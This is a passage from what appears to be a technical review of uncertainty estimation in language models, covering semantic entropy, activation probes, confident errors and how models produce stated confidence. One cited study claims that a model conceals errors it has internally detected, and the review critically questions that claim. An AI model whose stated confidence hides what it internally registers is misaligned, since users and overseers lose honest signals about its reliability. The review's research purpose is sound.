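In the 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues focused more narrowly on what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D, when only the random seed changed. They tested six chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and school arithmetic. The models answered in full sentences and were given no supporting text.

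Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.687 for a correctness probe on the model's final hidden state. The researchers argue that a probe can in principle detect every kind of error, so its lower score than semantic entropy suggests that most errors are arbitrary. That inference depends on the quality of the probe, which was trained on 400 questions per dataset and used only the final hidden state, though other layers and tokens often work better.

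For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average semantic entropy across its questions. This score detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

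Grouping answers was a weak point even in the *Nature* study. When the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The algorithm put these in different groups and so flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

More recent comparisons are less favourable to semantic entropy. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) compared 16 methods on the same sampled answers from four Llama and Qwen models, with five samples per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering. On mathematical word problems, it scored 0.51 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is close to chance, while a method that checked whether the same five samples contradicted the main answer reached 0.81. The samples therefore contained useful information that the grouping or the entropy calculation lost. The grouping may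 have failed because the models wrote out their reasoning on these problems, and two correct solutions with different steps may not imply each other.

### Estimating the spread from fewer samples

Generating ten extra answers per question takes a lot of compute, and ten are still too few to include every meaning. A meaning with a probability of 5% is missing from ten samples about 60% of the time. The formula gives no weight to missing meanings, so it tends to underestimate the true entropy.

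McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a remedy from ecologists, who have long had to estimate how many species a survey missed. If $f_1$ of the $n$ samples have a meaning that appeared only once, the share of the probability belonging to meanings already seen is about $1 - f_1/n$. For the split of 6, 3 and 1, this is 0.9. An existing correction multiplies each group's share by 0.9 and gives extra weight to groups that a sample of ten could easily have missed:

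$$H = -\sum_c \frac{0.9\,p(c)\,\ln\bigl(0.9\,p(c)\bigr)}{1 - \bigl(1 - 0.9\,p(c)\bigr)^{10}} \approx 1.06 \text{ nats},$$

compared with 0.90 before. The paper's own estimator replaces the 0.9 with a figure that also takes into account how similar the answers are. On four datasets and five models, its estimates from ten samples were closer than the uncorrected ones to a reference value from 100 samples. On biomedical questions, it cut the mean squared error by more than half for every model. An estimate of the number of possible meanings, with no entropy calculation at all, was among the best methods for detecting wrong answers. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, developed a further correction for unseen meanings that is competitive with specialised methods on the same task.

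*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses the probabilities of the sampled texts to get more information from each sample. If a model writes "Paris" with probability 0.8, that meaning has a probability of at least 0.8, however few samples there are. The method starts from a rough expectation of how many different meanings the answers to a question will have, learned from 200 other prompts, and updates its estimate after every sample. It stops sampling when the estimate is precise enough, so hard questions get more samples than easy ones.

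| Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA | AUROC with 2 samples | AUROC with 5 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.670 | 0.734 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.737 | 0.763 |

On average, the adaptive version needed 59% as many samples as the standard method to reach the same AUROC. It was often competitive using only one sample, but then there is no disagreement to measure, and the estimate depends on the probability of that one text. The study also suggests that five samples can be enough, since even the discrete version scored 0.85 to 0.87 on school arithmetic with five, far above Li and colleagues' result on a similar task.

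### Wrong answers that never vary

Better estimates of semantic entropy can't help detect a wrong answer when the true entropy is low. For the earlier question about a Welsh World Heritage Site, where 29 of the 30 samples gave the same wrong town, the semantic entropy is 0.15 nats. If a model repeats a wrong answer in all ten samples, the entropy is 0, just as it is when all ten samples give the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases, which they attribute to problems like misconceptions in the training data and systematic failures of reasoning.

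The limitation arises because entropy compares an answer with the other answers the model might give, not with the facts, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token probabilities could in principle catch some consistent errors, since a model can give the same answer every time while assigning a low probability to its wording. But the probability may also be low just because the answer can be phrased in many ways, which is the problem that semantic entropy was designed to avoid.

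A model can also be consistently wrong about facts it has learned. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then put each question in a slightly different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. They measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still fell on the certain side of that threshold.

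For Llama on TriviaQA, confident errors (as judged by semantic entropy) overlapped by 17% between two different settings, compared with 3% for random sets of errors of the same size, so they were not just noise. Chat-tuned models made a larger share of their errors with high certainty than base models did, but that comparison used token probabilities and doesn't isolate the effect of any one stage of training.

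The number of high-certainty errors measured can depend on the sampling settings. *HACK* (2025) found more of them in Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, which is expected because less random samples are more alike.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions produces low-entropy refusals, so entropy can't distinguish them from confident correct answers. Ten replies of "I don't know" form one group with an entropy of 0, although each expresses uncertainty. High entropy can be misleading too. Ten different correct answers to "Name a river in Europe" give the maximum entropy for ten samples, 2.30 nats.

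### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) asked in *Semantic Entropy Probes* whether a model's activations already contain the information that sampling reveals. If they do, a probe, once trained, could estimate semantic entropy without repeated sampling.

For each training question, the researchers generated one answer by always taking the most likely token, and saved its hidden states. They then sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and computed the discrete semantic entropy. The probe is a logistic regression like the correctness probes described earlier, but its labels are "high entropy" and "low entropy" instead of "correct" and "wrong", so it needs no reference answers.

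The cut-off $\gamma$ between high and low is the value that makes the two groups as uniform as possible. It minimises

$$\sum_{H_j < \gamma} (H_j - \bar H_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j \ge \gamma} (H_j - \bar H_{\text{high}})^2,$$

where $H_j$ is the entropy for question $j$ and the barred terms are the averages of the two groups. For four questions with entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.9, a cut in the middle gives a total of 0.09, and a cut after the first or third question gives 1.45. The first two questions therefore get the label "low" and the last two "high".

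The study covered five models, from Phi-3 Mini with 3.8 billion parameters to Llama-3-70B, and four question-answering datasets. For short answers, the probes predicted the entropy label with an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.95, and later layers generally worked better. For full-sentence answers, the best layer was more often in the middle of the network. The researchers suggest that in these answers the last layers mainly predict the next word, which often has little to do with the uncertainty of the answer as a whole.

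Predicting semantic entropy from activations at the last token of the question worked only slightly worse than predicting it from the last token of the answer. So even before a model writes any answers, its activations indicate how much those answers will vary. Semantic entropy is well suited to such early prediction because, unlike the correctness of a sampled answer, it doesn't depend on which answer the model happens to draw.

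A probe might achieve these scores by recognising types of question. The researchers suspect this happened for Llama-2-7B on the biomedical dataset, which has many yes-or-no questions. Those questions allow few answers, so their entropy tends to be low whether or not the model can answer them correctly. To test for such shortcuts, the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, although its training data included no questions with passages. The test shows that the probe responds to more than the wording of the question, but it could still be responding to the presence of a helpful passage. A control with irrelevant passages would have helped rule that out.

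### Comparison with correctness probes

Kossen and colleagues also used their entropy probes to predict which answers were wrong, and compared them with correctness probes trained on the same number of examples. On familiar datasets, the two performed about equally well. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of the correctness probes to 0.028 in favour of the entropy probes, depending on model and answer length. For Llama-2-7B, the correctness probes were better at most layers on three of the four datasets.

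When the researchers trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others, the entropy probes had the higher average AUROC for every model, by 0.022 to 0.105. The entropy probes still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples, which takes about ten times as much compute.

The researchers offer two explanations for the better transfer. First, semantic entropy may be easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model itself, while correctness depends on outside facts and sometimes on noisy grading. Consistent with this, the probes predicted entropy more accurately than correctness probes predicted correctness. Second, a correctness probe may learn which subjects the model is good at in one dataset, which doesn't help on the next. Both explanations fit the earlier finding that correctness directions differ between skills. But all four datasets consist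 of factual questions, so the test provides little evidence about transfer from trivia to mathematics, where correctness probes fail most clearly.

The comparison by Li and colleagues gives correctness probes a clearer advantage on familiar data. The table shows AUROCs averaged over their question-answering datasets.

| Source of confidence | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
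| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Correctness probe | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

For three of the models, the entropy probe predicted errors better than the entropy it was trained to approximate. This can happen because entropy from five samples is a noisy label, and fitting one probe to many questions averages out some of the noise. Stated confidence also beat sampled semantic entropy for three of the models, so sampling doesn't always give a better ranking than asking the model for its confidence. The ranking gap also depends on which internal signal is used. For Qwen3-8B, it is 0.19 with the correctness probe and 0.03 with the entropy probe.

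The two kinds of probe differ most on questions about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for correctness probes. Probes trained on entropy-based labels also failed to separate correct from incorrect answers. Part of the gap is probably due to the study's design, because the correctness probes read both correct and wrong answers supplied by the dataset for the same question, while semantic entropy gives every answer to a question the same score. On more ordinary questions, Qwen2-7B's P(True) was about as accurate as probes of its activations, so the advantage of reading activations was largely confined to misconceptions.

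A semantic entropy probe uses a model's activations to predict a property of its output distribution. Its success shows that hidden states encode how widely the model's answers would vary, which often accompanies error but is not the same as error. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) compares semantic entropy with the uncertainty a model expresses in words, and attributes overconfident errors to a mismatch between the two. Training can also shrink this mismatch without making the model's confident statements more reliable. If a model learns to repeat one answer more consistently but no more accurately, its semantic entropy falls closer to the low uncertainty it expresses.

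## Does a successful probe show that the model knows?

Several of the papers described so far have "know" in their titles. Their main evidence is that a classifier can predict correctness from a model's activations. The weaker claim this evidence can support is that the activations contain information about correctness that the stated confidence lacks, which the ranking gap measures. The stronger claim is that the model has its own estimate of whether it is right and could use that estimate when generating text.

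A successful probe may not establish either claim, for four reasons. It may only measure how hard the question is. It may track something other than what its label suggests. The model may not use the signal. And researchers fit the probe to graded answers but make no such adjustment to the stated confidence.

### Is the probe measuring difficulty?

Models make more mistakes on hard questions, so a classifier that recognises hard questions will predict errors even if it has learned nothing about how the model handled them. The usual check is a text-only baseline, a second classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text. If it predicts errors as well as the probe does, the activations have added nothing measurable.

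Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared a probe with a text baseline on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters solving hard mathematics problems. The baseline used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and how long the sentences were. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for the baseline. The researchers had decided in advance that only a lead of 0.05 would count as evidence that a probe was using information in the hidden states, and the probe's lead was smaller than that. Its lead was still reliably above zero, and adding its score to the text features improved the text classifier. The activations therefore contained some information that the text features missed,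 but the text features alone were almost as useful as the probe.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report a much larger difference. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe at the end of the first reasoning step predicted the final outcome with an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier based on word frequencies in that step reached 0.59. They conclude that the model conceals what it has detected. But word frequencies are a crude summary of a text, and a stronger text classifier might have predicted the outcome more accurately from the same step.

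*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much the choice of reader matters. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. It had to decide whether a statement followed from a few facts and rules. An earlier version of the experiment probed everything before the final-answer line, but in 56% of the answers checked, the model had already written the correct conclusion by then. The new version used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded answers that already stated a conclusion.

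| Information given to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Text, read by a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 |
| Text, as word frequencies | 0.641 |
| Length of the proof and of the prompt | 0.686 |
| Hidden states | 0.758 |
| Text, read by a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.770 |

The probe beats token probabilities by 0.243 but only ties with DeBERTa, a language model designed for classifying text. The tie depends on which answer is graded, because some responses give more than one final answer. When Kirin graded the first one instead of the last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe reached 0.777.

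A second set of 1,164 harder questions tested difficulty more directly. Token probabilities and six facts about each question, such as proof length and the number of rules, gave an AUROC of 0.681. The hidden states alone gave 0.683, and combining all of these gave 0.734. The gain of 0.053 from adding the hidden states had an interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so it may be zero.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. In 73 such pairs, the probe gave the correct answer the higher score 74% of the time, and a word-frequency classifier did so 75% of the time. Across all 237 pairs, the probe was right in 76% of those where the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner, but in only 52% of the others. Both classifiers may therefore have been detecting rushed answers. On GSM8K, the probe was right in 53% of pairs, which is consistent with chance.

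Yuan and colleagues made a similar comparison on four ordinary chat models. Wrong attempts had error scores 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher than correct attempts at the same problem, so some of the signal is specific to the individual attempt. For a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, correct attempts had the higher scores, but that comparison covered only 14 problems.

Another control replaces the model's activations with those of a different model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used the target model's own hidden states for the question, and others used those of another model given the same question. On full test sets, the other model's hidden states usually worked about as well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for much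 larger models fine-tuned to predict correctness. Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did.

A model's hidden states may still contain information about its own success that another model's lack. Two models in the study by Ashuach and colleagues were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's. On the questions where the models differed, probes on a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% over probes on the other model's for factual questions, and none for mathematics. The small factual advantage is consistent with the small model-specific part that Kadavath and colleagues found in P(IK). But the probes used hidden states from before the model had worked on the question, so the mathematics result is only weak evidence about information that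 appears during reasoning.

The difficulty objection weakens the stronger claim more than the weaker one. If a model's stated confidence doesn't reflect difficulty that its activations do, users still lose useful information. Similarly, a text reader that matches a probe shows that the information isn't hidden. It doesn't show that the activations lack the information, because the model used them to write the text.

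### Does the probe predict what its label suggests?

A probe can be almost perfect at one task and useless at a closely related one. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) built 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted errors in some of the earlier steps, such as 3 + 3 instead of 3 × 3. The model then continued from either the clean or the corrupted version. Because both versions came from the same problem, a probe could not tell them apart by recognising hard problems.

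The researchers tested the probe on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, running one of them in two modes. In all five set-ups, the probe detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98. On kinds of error missing from its training data, its AUROCs were above 0.91. The researchers then tested, on the corrupted problems alone, whether a higher probe score predicted that the error would make the final answer wrong. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance level.

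The authors describe this as knowing but not saying. But the failure test reused the detection probe, which they had trained to give every corrupted problem a high score. That training would do little to make the probe distinguish errors that spread from those that don't. The result shows that detecting an error is different from predicting its consequences. Testing whether the activations contain information about the consequences would require a probe trained on them. The outcome label is also noisy for this purpose. A problem counted as a failure only if the model solved its clean version, and the models solved just 23% to 31% of those. By the paper's formula, problems that the model got wrong both with and without the planted error fall into the comparison group.

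Probes trained on final correctness have a related weakness. Subhnil and colleagues restarted their models from many points in each failed solution to see whether they could still reach a correct answer. In some solutions, a single step ruined every later continuation. In others, which they call near misses, the model could have recovered until the end. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the correctness probe gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81% of the wrong solutions with one fatal step and to 47% of the near misses. A second probe on the same hidden states, trained on how often the restarts succeeded, ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order. The two probes' training differed in several ways, so the researchers can't say which difference caused the reversal. But the result shows that a probe's score for a failure depends on how the probe was trained as well as on the activations.

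A correctness probe may even track the model's own judgement of an answer instead of whether the answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled four models' answers to questions about mathematics and film actors, and selected one right and one wrong answer to each question. Each model then judged its own answers, and Lu kept only the pairs in which both judgements were confident. Correctness and judgement usually agree, so a probe could be tracking either one. The cases that can show which one it tracks are right answers the model rejects and wrong answers it endorses.

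Lu built a correctness direction by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from those for right ones, without using the models' judgements. In all eight tests of transfer from one subject to the other, this direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87. The activations came from the end of the answer, before the model was asked for a judgement.

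This test is harsh because it selects the cases where the model's judgement is mistaken. Any signal that overlaps with that judgement will do badly there, even if it predicts correctness well in general. The study doesn't estimate how common such cases are, but it suggests that some probes that seem to detect truth are partly detecting whether the model would stand by its answer. A ranking gap measured with such a probe would still be real, but it would partly reflect a difference between two of the model's own evaluations, one readable from its activations and the other stated in its words.

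### Does the model use the signal?

Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting its output. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. The most common method, steering, adds or removes a chosen direction in the activations while the model generates text.

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their error signal to improve mathematical accuracy in Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the steering experiment, they changed each hidden state $h$ to

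$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w,$$

where $\hat w$ is the probe's error direction, scaled to length 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the part of $h$ along that direction disappears, and with $\alpha = 2$ it is reversed. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points at most, and the strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points.

In the second experiment, the probe picked the most promising of 12 solutions. For the smaller model, the probe's choice was right 62% of the time, compared with 75% for the most common answer. At least one of the 12 solutions was correct for 88% of the problems. In the third experiment, asking the model to try again lowered accuracy by 3 points. Retrying only the answers that were wrong raised it by just 1 point. The last experiment mixed in hidden states from a correct solution. With an equal mixture, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 65% to 0.

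The authors conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal, but their experiments don't firmly support this. Choosing among finished solutions and asking for a second try don't test whether the model uses the signal. The poor choices among 12 solutions suggest that the probe's output reflects the problem more than the attempt, which is the difficulty objection again. Mixing hidden states reduced accuracy to 0, which shows that the mixture broke the model but gives little evidence about any one signal inside it. There is also some evidence that the signal is causal, since subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems that the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes solved. However, those figures fit 5 and 7 successes on 15 problems, so the gain may well be due to chance.

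*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its steering experiment, researchers gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They selected 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. In 25, its best answer had a large lead in probability over abstaining, and in the other 25 it had a small lead or none. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the steering direction. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of new questions. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

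The size of this effect is good evidence that the direction influences the decision to answer, but what the direction represents is somewhat uncertain. The researchers sorted the questions partly by the probability of abstaining, so the direction may include a simple push towards or away from the fifth option. They also attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from abstention to the real answers. But the model always chose its most probable option, so this shift is almost the same thing as the change in behaviour it is supposed to explain.

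The two studies changed different directions and measured different outcomes, as did two other steering experiments.

| Study | Direction changed | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Right or wrong reasoning | Accuracy in mathematics | Gains of 4 points at most |
| *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* | Right or wrong answer | Correct answers | A few borderline changes, similar in both directions |
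| Cho and colleagues | Right or wrong answer | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | At least 4 points more than control directions, in six models |
| *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* | High or low confidence | Abstention | From 66.5% to 7.0% |

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* offers an explanation that fits most of these results. A model can always begin a refusal, so one direction can be enough to trigger it. But a correct answer requires a specific fact, which a general push towards "correct" doesn't supply. Cho and colleagues' positive result may be compatible with this explanation, because a model may have both the truth and the popular misconception available on TruthfulQA, so a small push could decide between them.

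In the Gemma experiment, too, steering made the model answer more often without making it more accurate. The share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on those questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, and any information they held about correctness beyond the model's confidence did not help predict when it would abstain. The best reading of the dispute is that models act on something like confidence, while the evidence that they act on a separate signal of correctness is weak and mixed. Steering along a correctness direction and measuring whether stated confidence changes would test the gap between activations and statements more directly.

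### Is the comparison fair to stated confidence?

For the two GLM models described earlier, part of the raw difference in ECE came from using labels for the probes but not for the stated confidence. Recalibration partly corrects this imbalance by using the same labels to adjust the stated confidence. Its simplest form has three steps.

1. Take the graded answers used to train the probe and group them by stated confidence.
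2. Compute the share of correct answers in each group.
3. On new questions, replace each stated figure with the share for its group.

Suppose a model states 100% for 60 answers, of which 48 are correct, and 90% for 40 answers, of which 20 are correct. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.40, or 0.28. Recalibration replaces 100% with 80% and 90% with 50%. If new answers follow the same pattern, the ECE falls to 0. Recalibration can therefore remove a level gap without changing the model.

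The AUROC is 0.67 before and after, because the order of the figures hasn't changed. A map with flat stretches can change the AUROC a little, because it turns some ordered pairs into ties. A map that reverses the order of some figures can change it more. If a model's "90%" answers were right less often than its "80%" answers, step 3 would reverse their order and improve the ranking.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* applies temperature scaling to the probabilities of the answer options and describes AUROC as unaffected. This always holds with two options but not with four. Suppose one question has option probabilities of 0.50, 0.50, 0 and 0, and another has 0.48, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.17. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The top option stays at 0.50 for the first question but rises to 0.72 for the second, so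 the questions' confidence ranking reverses, which can change AUROC. The problem doesn't arise for stated confidence, which is a single number.

Sometimes recalibration can't make confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When Goel and colleagues asked for confidence scores, the replies clustered at the top and bottom of the scale, but the error rates of the two groups were indistinguishable. Recalibration would therefore give both groups roughly the same score.

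Even after the stated confidence is recalibrated, the probe keeps an advantage in ranking because it can learn from its labels which topics or formats the model handles badly in a particular dataset. Recalibration only maps one number to another, so it can't learn this. A fairer test would train a second classifier on the same labels, using the stated confidence and the text of the question and answer. If adding the activations still improves its AUROC on new questions, they contain information that the stated confidence and the text didn't provide. Subhnil and colleagues did part of this test when they added their probe's score to the text features.

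### Controls for a claim about hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, build several controls into a formal definition of hidden knowledge. For a question $q$, they compare every correct candidate answer $a$ with every wrong one $\tilde a$. A model's knowledge according to a scoring method $S$ is the share of these pairs that $S$ ranks correctly:

$$K(q; S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\bigr],$$

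where $\Omega$ is the set of pairs. The model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations has a higher average $K$ than every score based on its token probabilities, by a statistically significant margin. Since each comparison stays within one question, a probe gains nothing by recognising hard questions.

The researchers tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on questions that shared no facts with the test questions. The probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of P(True), the best competing score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

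One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. P(True) ranked 5 of the 8 pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all 8 correctly. In about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This is strong evidence that the activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than the token probabilities do. Like the result of Orgad and colleagues, it is evidence that the model can recognise a correct answer rather than produce one. The probe was also trained on labels that P(True) did not have, and the study does not compare it with a separate model that reads the text or with a probe on another model's activations. The study also does not measure the gap between the probe and stated confidence, because the researchers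 dropped stated confidence after it performed poorly in early tests.

A fuller set of controls would address each alternative explanation.

| Control | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| A strong text reader with the same labels | The information is visible in the text |
| Right and wrong answers to the same question | The probe recognises hard questions |
| A probe on another model's activations | Any capable model would give the same signal |
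| Cases where the model misjudges its own answer | The probe follows the model's opinion |
| Stated confidence recalibrated on the probe's labels | The statements are only on the wrong scale |
| Steering, compared with random directions | The model doesn't use the signal |

A claim about the ranking gap requires only the text reader and a comparison in which the stated confidence was given the same labels as the probe. The rest of the six controls matter when the claim is that the model itself knows.

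## How does a model produce the confidence it states?

Small models' stated confidence hardly varies. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models (models post-trained to follow instructions) on 524 trivia questions. A short prompt told them to answer and then give their confidence as a percentage. On average, 91.7% of the readable ratings were 95 or higher, with individual models ranging from 72.4% to 96.8%. Two models never gave a rating below 50.

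The ratings had an AUROC between 0.527 and 0.683. Nearly all of that ranking comes from the few answers with lower ratings. The ratings do contain some information about difficulty, since the average rating over all seven models had a rank correlation of 0.50 with how hard the question was. When Cacioli used ten verbal labels instead of a percentage, accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. That prompt asked for a rating of "the answer above" without asking for an answer, so the models may have returned only a label.

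Confidence ratings also depend on how researchers ask for them. In the Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, ratings from 0 to 100 had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with ratings on a five-label scale. A third prompt set the score at 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. If $p$ is the chance of being right, answering earns $p - 2(1-p)$ points on average, which is better than passing only when $p$ is above two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

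### Tracing a rating through Gemma

Google's Gemma 3 27B gives confidence ratings that cover more of the scale, which makes them easier to study. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to test two explanations. A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might evaluate each answer automatically, store the result and retrieve it on request.

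Gemma answered 77.4% of the trivia questions correctly, and its confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12. The rating prompt contained the question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break, instructions listing ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally "Confidence:". The model chooses its label at the final colon. A token's activations can depend only on the text up to that token, so the activations at the line break can't reflect the rating instructions that follow. If those activations already determine the rating, the model must have evaluated its answer before being asked to.

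The researchers first tried steering. They averaged the model's activations over 25 correct answers that Gemma had labelled "Almost certain", and subtracted the average over 25 correct answers that it had labelled "No chance". Because all 50 answers were correct, the resulting direction captures differences in the rating, not in correctness. Adding this direction at the line break raised the ratings of other answers, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the network's 62. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token just after the line break, or at the token just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word.

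In the patching experiment, they replaced the network's initial representation of the answer with an average taken from other prompts. Confidence fell to the lowest label. They then restored the original activations at a single position and layer and measured the recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{original} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. For example, a rating that had dropped from 0.85 to 0.05 would rise to about 0.24 after the line break was restored.

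Noising tests whether the confidence rating depends on the activations at a particular token position. The researchers replaced the activations at one position with their average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers. This partly disrupted the ratings when done at the line break or the final colon, but not when done at the token after the line break.

These results don't show whether the line break stores a level of confidence or the content of the answer, from which the model later works out a rating. To test this, the researchers swapped line-break activations between different questions. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the opposite swap raised it. These shifts exceeded the disruption from swaps between questions with similar ratings. The line break therefore carries a level of confidence that still affects the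 rating when moved to an unrelated question.

The last intervention blocked attention, the mechanism that lets the computation at one token use information from earlier tokens. It used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to the question and answer | About 10%, no more than in a control | None |
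| Final colon to the line break | About 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break to the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |

The order of the layers suggests that information moves from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon. This supports the idea of a stored evaluation, but the modest effects suggest that the line break is only one of several routes. With the longer prompt, cutting the final colon off from the line break changed nothing, probably because the information also passes through the roughly 100 tokens of instructions between them. When the researchers hid the answer's last token from everything after it, half of the ratings changed. When they let only the line break read that token, 20% changed, so this route is important.

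Kumaran and colleagues conclude that confidence forms while the model writes its answer. However, their interventions show only that Gemma evaluates a finished answer as it reads it back in a new prompt. They point out that identical text produces identical activations, whether the model wrote it or read it. But the text was not identical, because the confidence instructions came at the start of the prompt that originally produced the answers.

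The researchers found similar effects at the line break in Qwen2.5-7B and, for Gemma, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Results differed somewhat in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral AI that wrote out its reasoning before answering. Patching and swapping at the line break still changed its ratings, but noising there had no effect. Probes showed that information about the coming rating built up along the reasoning and was about as strong at its last token as at the line break. At the final colon, the model can apparently retrieve the evaluation from the reasoning even when the line break is disrupted. Probing only one token after a long chain of reasoning may therefore miss other copies of the signal.

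### Does the stored evaluation track correctness?

Kumaran and colleagues also asked whether the rating is just a summary of token probabilities. They predicted Gemma's ratings from six such summaries, including the average and the lowest log-probability in the answer, and then added the activations at the line break. The share of variance that only the activations explain is

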